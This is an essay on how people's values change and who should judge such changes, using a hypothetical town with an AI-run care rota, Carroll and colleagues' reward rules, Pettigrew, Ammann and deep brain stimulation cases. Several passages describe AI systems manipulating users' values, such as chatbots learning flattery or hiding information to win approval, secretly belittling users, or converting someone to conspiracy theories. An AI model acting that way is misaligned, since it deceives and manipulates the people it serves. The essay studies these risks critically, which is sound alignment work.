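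*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured values. It followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, and compared each person's predictions with their actual change. Averaged over all measures, people underestimated the size of future change by 0.72 standard deviations. The largest errors came from people who changed in directions that most people consider undesirable. On one personality measure, students whose scores fell by an average of 12 points out of 100 had predicted a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of nearly 8. The ratings of values followed the same pattern.

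Part of the measured change was probably noise, since people answer the same questions slightly differently on different days even when they haven't changed. Molouki and colleagues used two personality tests, and the one that gave more consistent answers over two weeks was the only measure that didn't fit the general pattern. The participants were also all young, and nobody followed them for ten years. The evidence therefore suggests but doesn't prove that people underestimate changes in their values, and the size of the error is uncertain.

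If older people make the same kind of error over longer periods, the original residents may have foreseen that they would come to appreciate punctual visits, but not that they would stop minding who came.

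## Rules that consult more than one judge

If neither the original nor the changed residents have a clear right to decide alone, the council could look for a rule that takes account of both. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring what an AI system does to someone whose values change. Six would also help a council decide whether to go back. The other two restrict the system instead: one forbids it to influence the person's values, and the other makes it look only one step ahead.

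### Six rules and two cases

Bob scores each conspiracy theory at −100 before his conversion and at +100 after it. Derek longs to be a poet but dislikes being one, and he scores each step of a poet's life at −10 once he is living it. The system can encourage Derek to write or leave him alone. If it stops encouraging him, he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns.

*Initial reward* scores every step by the values the person had at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, three conspiracy theories score −300, so the system should leave him alone. A system that ignores later values can still have reason to change them. Judged by Derek's original ambition, the best plan is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though this turns the ambition into an aversion. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start and never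 updates this. If Charlie approved of unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

*Final reward* scores every step by the values the person has at the end. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but it lets the system choose its own judge. Once converted, Bob gives +100 even to the theory that converted him, so the system gains by converting him even if it can act only once. For Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that he regains his ambition just in time to approve of the life he disliked. Carroll and colleagues think this rule resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. A chatbot may then learn to win them over by flattery or by hiding information.

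*Real-time reward* scores each step by the values the person has at the time. Under this rule, converting Bob becomes worthwhile from the third step. The system should leave Derek alone, since he would be unhappy as a poet.

*Natural-shift reward* uses the values the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing. Bob would have stayed in his natural state, so the system should leave him there. Derek would have kept his ambition, so the system should make him a poet. It also gives no credit for improving someone's values if they would not have improved without help.

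*Privileged reward* uses one chosen set of values throughout. It works if somebody has chosen those values well, but how to choose them was the original problem. Even good values can be self-defeating, as Derek's ambition is if the system acts on it. Some philosophers would privilege what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody can reach that state to tell us what they would want.

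*ParetoUD* gives every possible judge a veto. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which a plan has if:

expected score of the plan by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by θ, for every set of values θ the person could come to have

Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that it could not improve according to some values without making it worse according to others. Bob's natural values rule out converting him, and the unhappy poet's values rule out making Derek a poet. The table shows what the system should do under each rule if Bob starts in his natural state.

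| Rule | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Final reward | Convert him | Make him a poet, then let him stop |
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Natural-shift reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen values | Depends on the chosen values |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

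ParetoUD avoids harm in both cases by having the system do nothing. Carroll and colleagues consider this caution its main weakness, because doing nothing may be the only plan that passes when people's possible values differ widely. They suggest that developers in that situation should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Scoring the two rotas

Suppose the town's two judges give the rotas these invented scores for each year of service:

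| | Old rota | AI-run rota |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 10 | 4 |
| Changed judge | 3 | 8 |

At the ten-year review, returning scores 10 and staying scores 4 under initial reward. If residents keep their new values whatever the council does, staying scores 8 and returning scores 3 under both final and real-time reward.

But living under the old rota might change residents again. Suppose that two years after a return, they would again value familiar carers as they once did. By real-time reward, the town would score 3 instead of 8 in each of those two years and 10 instead of 8 in every later year, so the return would break even after seven years. A council could therefore follow the changed judge's scores at every step and still go back, because going back would replace the changed judge.

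To use natural-shift reward, the council has to estimate what residents would have valued if it had never bought the system. If there is a 30% chance that they would have come to prefer punctuality anyway, the old rota scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 and the AI-run rota scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. The AI-run rota scores higher only if that chance is above 6/11, or about 55%. A similar town that kept its coordinators might provide some evidence of how likely the shift was.

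Under ParetoUD, the original judge would have blocked the purchase in the first year, because it scores the AI-run rota 6 points below the old one. In the tenth year, doing nothing means keeping the AI-run rota, and the changed judge blocks the return. The rule protects whichever rota the town already has, so a company that got its system installed without consulting anyone could rely on the rule to keep it there.

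This result depends on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues intend the baseline to be a world without the system. If the council compares the AI-run rota with the rota it would have had without the system, the original judge can still object in the tenth year, and keeping the AI-run rota fails the test.

Unanimity still allows some changes. Suppose the council could tell the software to send a familiar carer whenever one can arrive on time. Suppose also that the original judge gives this option 7 and the changed judge gives it 9. In the tenth year, both judges prefer it to the present service. In the first year, the original judge would have blocked it, since 7 is less than 10.

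The council could instead add up the scores. If both judges count equally, the old rota wins by 13 to 12. If the original judge has 40% of the weight and the changed judge 60%, the old rota scores 5.8 and the AI-run rota 6.4, so the town should stay with the AI-run rota. The two rotas tie when the original judge's weight is 5/11, or about 45%. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the decision, so the council needs a reason for its choice of weights.

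### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) offers a way to set such weights. He had spent more than ten years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who decides for them all.

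The chief executive can rely on her own beliefs, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true and she has already considered the evidence they provide. She may not rely only on her own values. She should score each outcome by a weighted average:

value of an outcome = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U is the score that one self gives the outcome, and the weights α (alpha) add up to 1. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

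In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it would let her decide little for herself, but the job would probably teach her to value conformity. She would then like police work slightly more than she would now like conservation work. She should join the police if her later selves get nearly all the weight in the decision, but choose conservation if her present self gets much of it.

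Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely other selves are connected to the one making the decision. He considers whether one self has benefited from the other's sacrifices, how many memories, beliefs and other mental states they share, and how similar their values are. The original residents might get some weight for their sacrifice, since they paid to keep staff trained for a return they might never want.

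Giving more weight to selves with similar values weakens the protection that a return might have offered the original judge. As residents' values drift, they give their earlier selves less weight, so the original judge has the least influence when the two judges disagree most. In the first year, the same consideration would reduce the weight of the changed judge. A town that applied Pettigrew's rule correctly both times could reject the system in the first year and, if it had been bought anyway, refuse to remove it in the tenth.

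The result may also depend on how finely the council describes its options. Pettigrew acknowledges this difficulty and proposes a description that includes everything any of the selves ever cares about. "The human-run rota" is too coarse a description for the town. The original judge gave 10 to a rota with familiar carers, and might give only 5 if the coordinators could hire only strangers. If the changed judge still gave it 3, equal weights would favour staying, by 12 to 8. The dispute seemed to be about weights, but it would then depend on whether the council could bring back the familiar carers.

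### Putting the scores on one scale

Weights mean little unless a point from one judge is worth as much as a point from the other. Decision theorists usually measure how strongly someone values an outcome by comparing it with gambles between the best and worst outcomes she can think of. If a resident finds the AI-run rota as good as a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, its score is 40% of the way up her scale. But the numbers at the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, so doubling the changed judge's scores, to 6 and 16, would describe the same choices. With equal weights, though, the AI-run rota would now win by 20 to 16.

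One proposed solution scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who kept imagining worse outcomes would raise his score for everything else, including lemon ice cream, without liking it any more. If the town's two rotas were the only outcomes, each judge would give one rota 1 and the other 0, so the scores would not show how strongly either judge felt.

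Another solution is to find outcomes that a person values exactly as much as she used to. Aneri might say that she still likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and by the same amount as before. But a full description of either outcome includes her job, which she now values differently, so Pettigrew thinks such outcomes will be hard to find.

He suggests comparing differences instead. A resident might say that the AI-run rota has risen in her estimation by as much as the gap she used to see between it and no visits at all. If her old scores for these were 4 and 0, her present score for the AI-run rota is 8. She might also say that the old rota has fallen by as much as the gap she used to see between it and half as many visits. If her old scores for those were 10 and 3, her present score for the old rota is 3. Two such judgments are enough to put her past and present scores on the same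 scale.

This method requires the changed judge to remember how strongly she once felt. It also assumes that she answers honestly. Carroll and colleagues point out that natural Bob could prevent his conversion by exaggerating how much he would hate it. Converted Bob could then exaggerate in the other direction, and neither would have a reason to stop. Residents who knew that the council would average their scores with those of later residents could likewise give the old rota 100 and the AI-run rota 0.

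### Scores for lives nobody leads

Some scores may not be relevant. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. He concludes that it doesn't matter how she would feel about a life if she didn't lead it, so the preference for marriage she would have if she stayed single is no reason to marry.

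Pettigrew reaches a similar result, because on his account a self evaluates only the world it lives in. He imagines a restaurant with two menus. On the first, diners take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and are then served the sorbet. On the second, they take a pill that makes them hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and are then served the chocolate. Everyone who takes either pill prefers chocolate, but the sorbet menu is clearly better, since its diners love what they get.

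This undermines the common argument that people should make a change because they will be glad they did. For Pettigrew, it isn't enough that the changed judge would prefer the AI-run rota by 8 to 3. If the council never buys the system, and residents' values would otherwise stay the same, no changed judge will ever live under the old rota, so the 3 is irrelevant. Keeping the old rota then scores 10 with every self. Buying the system scores 4 with the original judge and 8 with the changed one, so its average can't exceed 8 whatever the weights, and the town should not buy it.

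Pettigrew discusses the same difficulty with nudges, which steer people towards one option by slightly changing how a choice is presented. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steers approve of it afterwards. But if the nudge has changed their values, they may approve only because of that change.

Whether or not the council restores the old rota, the changed judge exists at the review and the original judge is part of the town's past. Both judges' scores therefore count for both rotas, and with 40% of the weight on the original judge and 60% on the changed one, staying again wins by 6.4 to 5.8. The result is different if a return would also restore residents' old values. With 40% of the weight on past residents, 20% on present ones and 40% on future ones, returning scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.6, compared with 6.4 for staying. On this approach, a full return can be worthwhile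 where an outer return would not be.

Some difficulties remain even if we ignore lives that nobody leads. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is better for someone while desires determine what is good for her. Suppose the woman would enjoy being married but still prefer being single, and would hate single life if she had it. If she marries, single life would have been better for her according to her preferences, but according to her desires, marriage is good for her and single life would have been bad.

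### What the reversal test can detect

Both of the town's judges favour the rota they are living with, which might be a bias towards the familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines *status quo bias* as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. It cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. Most customers chose what they already had: 60.2% of those with reliable supplies and 58.3% of those with unreliable supplies. Only 5.7% of the reliable group chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service, and only 5.8% of the unreliable group chose the more reliable one.

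The reversal test is meant to expose a bias toward the status quo. People who think that increasing some quantity would be bad should ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they object to both, they have to explain why the present level is better than those just above and below it. Most quantities that can vary continuously have only a few such levels, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

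The council could use the test on a version of its software that lets a familiar carer arrive up to ten minutes late. If residents reject both a twenty-minute limit and a five-minute one, they should give the council a reason for preferring ten. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs or the risk of a large loss can justify keeping the status quo. Transition costs might, for example, justify the United States in not switching to the metric system. If residents can give no such reason, the council should suspect bias.

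The test is harder to apply to the original choice, because a switch between two different rotas has no opposite direction. A critic can still use it to question ParetoUD, which blocked both the purchase and the return. A defender of the rule has to explain why the town's present rota deserves protection in both cases. They could answer that caution limits what an AI system can do to people's values, but this is a weaker reason to keep a system that has already changed them.

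Bostrom and Ord also propose a *double reversal test*. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and that people use a safe, permanent treatment to cancel the effect. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. If it would be absurd to damage their brains to prevent this, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

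The person running this test imagines every stage with the values she has now. If a town actually lived through these stages, its residents might refuse to go back because they had overcome their bias, or because their values had changed along the way. Bostrom and Ord allow for a similar ambiguity when they discuss students who were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar. About 90% declined to swap, perhaps because they had become attached to their gifts, which need not be a mistake. The test can reveal that a judge favours the present without a reason, but it can't be used to choose between residents who care about familiar carers and residents who care about punctuality if both can explain their preference.

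### The same scores for corruption and improvement

An AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so the rules have to treat the two alike. Final and real-time reward would get Diana exercising but would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Natural-shift reward and ParetoUD would protect Bob but leave Diana on the couch. Initial reward would also leave her there if she starts out tired.

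Carroll and colleagues accept that a designer could choose the right values by hand in two simple cases like these. But a social media feed may influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and nobody could make that choice separately for every influence.

The scores for the two rotas have the same limitation. Suppose that in one town, the company that sells the system spent ten years persuading residents that wanting a familiar carer was childish. In another, residents found that punctual visits let them take their medicines on time and keep appointments with friends. Both towns could have scores of 10 and 4 for the original judge and 3 and 8 for the changed one, so the same weights would give both the same answer. Pettigrew's weights use more information, but the residents of both towns might be equally connected to their earlier selves. To treat the towns differently,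 a council would have to know how their residents came to change.

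## Judging the change of values by how it came about

If a council knew how its residents' values had changed, it could use that knowledge to decide whose judgment counts. Under one proposal, a judge whose values have changed has authority only if the change came about legitimately. The council could then examine how the change happened without first settling whether punctuality matters more than a familiar face.

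Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment, develops this idea in a series of forum posts called "The Value Change Problem". Her workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, reduces the argument to three claims:

1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems have a growing capacity to affect how people's values change.

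She concludes that developers can go wrong in two ways, by causing illegitimate changes and by preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, defends the first claim by pointing out that nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world. People keep meeting things they have no values about yet, and then have to form some. A resident who had never imagined software choosing her carer had no view about it until it happened. Ammann finds it unrealistic that people already held, and merely discovered, every value they ever adopt, including values about things they once had no concept of. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. For example, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can prevent violence.

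People can replace a value, add one or refine one. A resident who comes to care about punctuality while still caring who visits her has added a value, and her earlier self may have little reason to object. Her earlier and later selves conflict mainly when the new value replaces the old one.

For the second claim, Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks and slowly learns to enjoy them. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Since both end up with the same value, whatever is wrong with the second change must lie in how it happened. Ammann suggests two criteria: how far the person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Ammann offers these as a starting point and expects grey areas. If a video site's recommendations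 turn someone into a jazz fan, nobody has coerced him, but he didn't set out to change either, and the site may have made it harder for him to stop watching.

### Three ways to come to prefer punctual visits

Suppose the residents of three towns all started out valuing familiar carers and now all prefer punctual ones. In the first town, they learned from experience that punctual visits helped with medicines and appointments. This change does fairly well by Ammann's criteria, but nobody set out to appreciate punctuality, and a resident who disliked the experiment couldn't leave it because the council ran only one rota. The change would be more clearly legitimate if, in the third year, any resident could have asked for her old carer back.

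In the second town, residents spent years asking for the same carer each week and being told that the system couldn't arrange it. They stopped asking, and eventually they stopped minding. Nobody lied to them or tried to change their values, but they had no way to redirect what was happening, so the change does badly on both criteria. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who don't take preferences at face value when unequal power has shaped them.

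But people also adapt to losses that nobody could have prevented. A woman who goes blind and comes to love the radio had no way to redirect the process either, and few people would say her new taste has no authority. The relevant difference may be that the council could have offered an alternative and didn't. If so, Ammann's criteria need a further judgment about which alternatives the council owed its residents.

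In the third town, the company that sells the system persuaded people. Persuasion isn't illegitimate in itself, since a friend might have talked the jazz listener into his first concert. If the company published figures on missed medicines, and the old coordinators replied in the same newsletter, residents could weigh the arguments and ignore them if they liked. It would be different if the company secretly instructed the booking chatbot to belittle anyone who asked for someone they knew.

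*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots tried to make some people's moral judgments stricter and other people's more lenient. The shifts were still present 14 days later, whereas the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, with chatbots told to recommend nothing, soon faded. The two experiments measured different things, so they don't prove that intent makes the difference, and two weeks is short compared with ten years. But they give the council a reason to ask what the company told its chatbot to do.

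An AI system can also prevent people from changing their values for good reasons. Ammann describes one way this could happen, based on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*. When people start to measure something they value, they pay attention to what the measure captures and get worse at noticing the rest. The AI-run rota logs every arrival to the minute, but not whether the carer knew the resident's name. People who read a punctuality report every month may stop noticing what it leaves out. This could happen even in the first town, where residents learned from experience but the system influenced which parts of that experience they noticed.

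### Tests for legitimate change

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. One concern was that an AI might lead users to make inauthentic value judgments, meaning ones that don't fit the users' own deeper values. In their example, someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest understands its ecological importance, but an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs first. The researchers couldn't observe users' values, so they rated only the potential for such distortion, for example when a user handed a moral judgment over to the AI. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

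Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A person's approval at the time is therefore weak evidence that an influence was legitimate. Regret may be better evidence, and some users who sent AI-written messages later said the words weren't really theirs. But if persuasion is thorough enough, people won't regret it. The framework also compares a judgment with the person's own values, which is hard to do when those values have changed.

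Some apparent changes of values may be random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers which preferences an AI system should follow when people give different moral answers at different times. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which the system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and from random variation. There is good reason to count a later answer if the person reached it by deliberating over all the information. The paper concludes that developers need to understand the mechanism behind a change before they can choose a remedy. A council could detect random variation by holding two votes a few months apart, but two identical results wouldn't reveal why residents' values had changed.

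Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how an AI system may affect people's preferences. It should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper values and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. It must not increase her factual errors. This would rule out a campaign of false statistics, but not one that taught residents to think it childish to want a familiar carer, because the constraint doesn't cover moral disagreement. The person must also endorse the whole course of events when she looks back. This endorsement is defined by her preferences at the end, so the changed judge decides, and successful persuasion would pass.

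The fifth constraint limits the amount of influence, whatever the person thinks of it:

sum over time of d(preferences with the system, preferences without it) ≤ B

Here d is the distance between the preferences one would expect in the two cases, and B is an "influence budget". Suppose residents give punctuality a weight of 0.2 out of 1, and would have kept doing so under the old rota. In the town with the persuasive company, the weight rises by 0.03 a year and reaches 0.5 after ten years. The yearly distances are 0.03, 0.06 and so on up to 0.30, which add up to 1.65. In the town that learned from experience, residents notice the benefits at once, so the weight jumps to 0.5 in the first year and stays there. The distance is then 0.3 every year, for a total of 3 over ten years. A budget of 2 would therefore allow the company's slow campaign but rule out the faster change that came from experience.

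A different baseline could change this result. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open and suggest, for example, comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences are harmful, as with addiction. But choosing the baseline then requires a view about which changes are improvements.

### Fixed values and drifting ones

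One reader of Ammann's series objected that people should never want a change in their *terminal* values, the things they value for their own sake. Only *instrumental* values, which concern the means to those ends, should change. On this view, residents of the first town always wanted good care and found out that punctuality was part of it. Decision theory gives the objection some support. Someone who stops wanting a thing will usually do less to bring it about, so the change looks like a loss by her present values. Ammann notes that under standard expected utility theory, any real change of values is either undesirable or irrational.

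She replies that one can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same. If a man comes to love poetry, perhaps he only ever wanted pleasure and found a new source of it. This kind of explanation fits every possible change, so it can't predict any of them, such as whether he will like jazz next. It would also let the company in the third town claim that residents always wanted good care and the company merely showed them what good care is. The argument from decision theory has a different weakness. It relies on the person's earlier values to judge the change, but the two judges disagree about whether those values are the right standard.

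The opposite view is that people should let their values drift. On this view, values are habits of judging, and people can observe them drifting only from a fixed viewpoint, which is itself made up of such habits. The fear of drift may then be little more than attachment to the values people happen to have. Circumstances gave them those values, so if the circumstances change, the values may as well change too. Another argument is that most people would be troubled if a racist group arranged its members' lives so that they never changed their minds, so to be consistent, they should hesitate to do the same for values they approve of.

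Critics reply that every value has causes, so knowing that circumstances produced a value doesn't show whether it is worth keeping. The advice to let values go is also a value judgment, and people who care about not causing suffering have no reason to accept it just because they might have had different values. People's efforts to guide their own values are among the circumstances that shape them, so a town could let its values drift freely and still resist the company's campaign. But circumstances also produced the residents' first-year values, which counts against treating those values as a neutral baseline for measuring later changes.

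### Judges who know both sides

If neither judge is neutral, the council might look for a better-placed one. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all of the people who have experienced both. Recent work on AI gives a similar reason for trusting later judgments. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that people who reflect afterwards can consider consequences and missed opportunities they couldn't have known about at first, while immediate feedback may overemphasize surface qualities.

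Mill knew that some people who have experienced higher pleasures later settle for lower ones. He thought they had lost the capacity for the higher ones, often for lack of time or opportunity to keep it up. This closely resembles the town that was worn down, whose residents have experienced both rotas. Mill could disqualify them on the grounds that they can no longer enjoy what they gave up. To decide which experienced people are competent judges, he therefore needs to know how they changed, which the test of legitimacy was meant to establish.

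Other philosophers appeal to an idealised version of the person. In one well-known account by Peter Railton, which Shemmer (2011) examines in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for a person if:

her fully informed and rational self, considering her actual situation, would want her to want it

The last few words matter because the two selves may enjoy different things. Proving theorems isn't good for a labourer just because his informed self has learned to love it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, similarly relies on what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. The privileged-reward rule leaves someone to choose the values, and an account of this kind could supply them.

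Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, describes two objections to relying on what a person's informed self would want. First, the person may not care what her informed self wants. To understand how tactless remarks hurt her friends, the informed self needs empathy that the person herself may lack, so its wishes may move her no more than someone else's craving for chocolate moves a person who hates it. Second, there may be no such informed self. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of indifference means choosing which sensibilities to have. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

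Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), also argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post, reconstructs his argument by going through the ways a judge could learn about different lives. In the town's case, a judge who only reads about the two rotas would miss whatever people can learn only by living with them. A judge who lives with one and then the other carries memories into the second life, and someone who has loved her carer for ten years won't experience punctual strangers as a newcomer would. If she forgets the first life before starting the second, she may reach a separate verdict in each, and somebody still has to weigh one against the other.

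The post's objection is that this argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which no moral theory can provide. People often make rough comparisons between lives, and some pairs of lives may have no exact ranking. Norlin also doubts that Rosati has shown an ideal adviser to be impossible. He points out that her objections don't apply if "full information" means only what the person herself can know.

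A council could find judges of this more modest kind by asking volunteers to spend three months with each rota, half starting with the old one and half with the new, and then asking which they prefer. Varying the order would show whether it affects their preference, and every volunteer would have recent experience of both services. But three months may be too short to get to know a carer, and volunteers who have read the company's newsletter for ten years will still be influenced by it.

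### Who applies the test

This problem affects every test of legitimacy, because somebody has to apply it:

1. The changed judge has authority only if its values changed legitimately.
2. Somebody has to decide whether they did.
3. That decision depends on values, such as a view about how much pressure is too much.
4. Those values may also have changed, perhaps through the same process.
5. Somebody then has to decide whether that change was legitimate, and so on.

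In the third town, the company may have spent ten years presenting its campaign as public education. If the residents whose values changed apply Ammann's criteria, they may sincerely report that they made up their own minds. The original residents might have made the opposite mistake. If they thought no company should ever advertise to people who need care, they would have condemned even accurate figures about missed medicines.

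A test that avoids the third step is hard to find. If a change is illegitimate whenever something acts directly on the brain, antidepressants are suspect. If voluntary changes are always legitimate, then so is a personality change that nobody warned the patient about. If approving each change in advance is enough, someone could accept money for a pill that makes her slightly more callous, and then be slightly readier to accept the next one.

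One reply is that the test concerns only procedure. An inspector can find out who paid for the campaign, whether residents could have kept their old carers and whether anyone heard the other side, without having an opinion about punctuality. Two people who disagree about carers may still agree about lying. The service is also less likely to have changed what residents think about lying than what they think about carers, so the regress may stop in practice at values that haven't been changed. But it may not stop there if the company also tried to change residents' views on persuasion. Even honest inspectors would need a standard for cases like the video site, where nobody lied but people weren't entirely free.

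Another reply is to use only a test that both judges accept. The changed judge's acceptance adds little by itself, since the company's persuasion may have produced it too. The original judge's acceptance provides more protection, provided the council records it before the change begins. Residents could agree in the first year on what would count as undue influence, and an outsider could apply their definition in the tenth. This resembles the argument from prior consent, but it fixes only the test and leaves the ranking of the rotas open. If the two judges can't agree on a test, however, the council has no way to decide whether the change was legitimate.

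Shemmer's discussion suggests a version that depends less on what either judge happens to accept. He imagines someone whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. That self may now want her to convert too, but it can't give her a reason she could reasonably accept. Shemmer therefore requires that the informed self's advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to her or to somebody she has good reason to trust. The council could apply the same requirement to a change in values. A resident of the first town could justify the change to her earlier self by telling her about the medicines and the appointments. A resident who now finds it childish to want a familiar carer would have much less to offer as justification.

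This test would wrongly reject some good changes. If L. A. Paul is right about transformative experience, a new parent may be unable to justify her new values to the person she was before. Agnes Callard, whom Ammann also draws on, describes a middle course in which people pursue something because they partly sense its value before they can fully appreciate it, as the jazz listener did. His earlier self couldn't have followed everything he would later say about jazz, but he had enough reason to keep listening.

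Even if the changed judge fails every test, the original judge doesn't automatically regain its authority, since it still has experience of only one rota. The council might do better to repair the process and then ask residents again. Repairing it would mean publishing who paid for the campaign, letting the coordinators reply, and offering the old rota to anyone who wants to try it.

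## Bringing the earlier judge back: brain stimulation and saved AI states

By the tenth year, the council can consult only the changed judge, its current residents. Anyone who wants the original judge's opinion has to rely on records, memories or guesses. In two kinds of case, people can come closer to consulting the earlier judge directly. Doctors can switch off a device in a patient's brain and repeat their question, and developers can save a copy of an AI system and run it years later.

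### What stops when the current stops

In *deep brain stimulation*, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a device under the skin of the chest that sends a current through them. Doctors mostly use it for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease and dystonia, which makes muscles contract involuntarily. American regulators approved it for Parkinson's disease in 2002 and allowed it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder in 2009, according to *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*. How it works is still unclear. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) discuss the hypothesis that the current inhibits nearby neurons much as an injury would, but only while it flows.

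The treatment can also change how patients feel and decide. Schermer (2011), in *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation*, gives rates of 2–28% for mania or its milder form, hypomania, and 1.5–25% for depression. These ranges are too wide to predict any one patient's risk. Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016), in *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, found that stimulation made people with the disorder decide more impulsively, on less evidence. The current may not cause all such changes. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a review of research on Parkinson's patients, suggests that small injuries from implanting the electrodes probably contribute.

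Most effects of brain stimulation on the mind stop when the current stops, though they can take a few hours to wear off. They are reversible in the stronger of Pugh's two senses because someone controls when they end. But the electrodes leave scars, so switching off the device doesn't restore the patient's brain to how it was before surgery. Pugh also mentions two patients who developed epilepsy after receiving the treatment for chronic pain.

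Years of stimulation may also have effects that outlast it. The clearest evidence comes from dystonia. *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia* notes that symptoms can return quickly if stimulation stops within the first few years but may stay away if it stops later. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* describes five patients who stayed better after stimulation ended. Their implants had been in place for a median of 76 months, and doctors followed them for a median of 18 months afterwards. *Long-term effects of pallidal deep brain stimulation in tardive dystonia* includes a patient whose device was accidentally off for a long period. Her symptoms didn't return, so the device stayed off.

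These are a handful of patients, and most of the five stopped because they had already been well for a long time, so their cases don't indicate how common lasting effects are. Some of them might have recovered without treatment. As late as 2021, Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues wrote in *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia* that nobody knew how fast symptoms reappear in dystonia of the neck. All this evidence also concerns movement, so it leaves open whether years of stimulation can permanently change what a patient prefers.

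Pugh finds the lasting effects less worrying because they seem to take years to develop, which gives patients time to stop the treatment first. This is less reassuring if the treatment affects judgment, because patients would decide whether to stop while still being stimulated. Meier and D'Sa think doctors should warn patients that long-term use might eventually make it impossible to consult their unstimulated selves.

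### A patient who chose to give up his judgment

Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received a brain implant, its stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed.

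No stimulation setting let the patient both think clearly and move well. In a later article, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*) explain that as his disease progressed, the range of current strong enough to help him move but weak enough to spare his judgment had narrowed. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but clear-headed, or in a psychiatric hospital, manic but able to move and do most everyday things.

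The patient's doctors asked him whether he wanted the stimulation while it was off, when they considered him competent. He chose to have it on. A psychiatric hospital then admitted him, as he wished, to a long-stay ward under a legal commitment.

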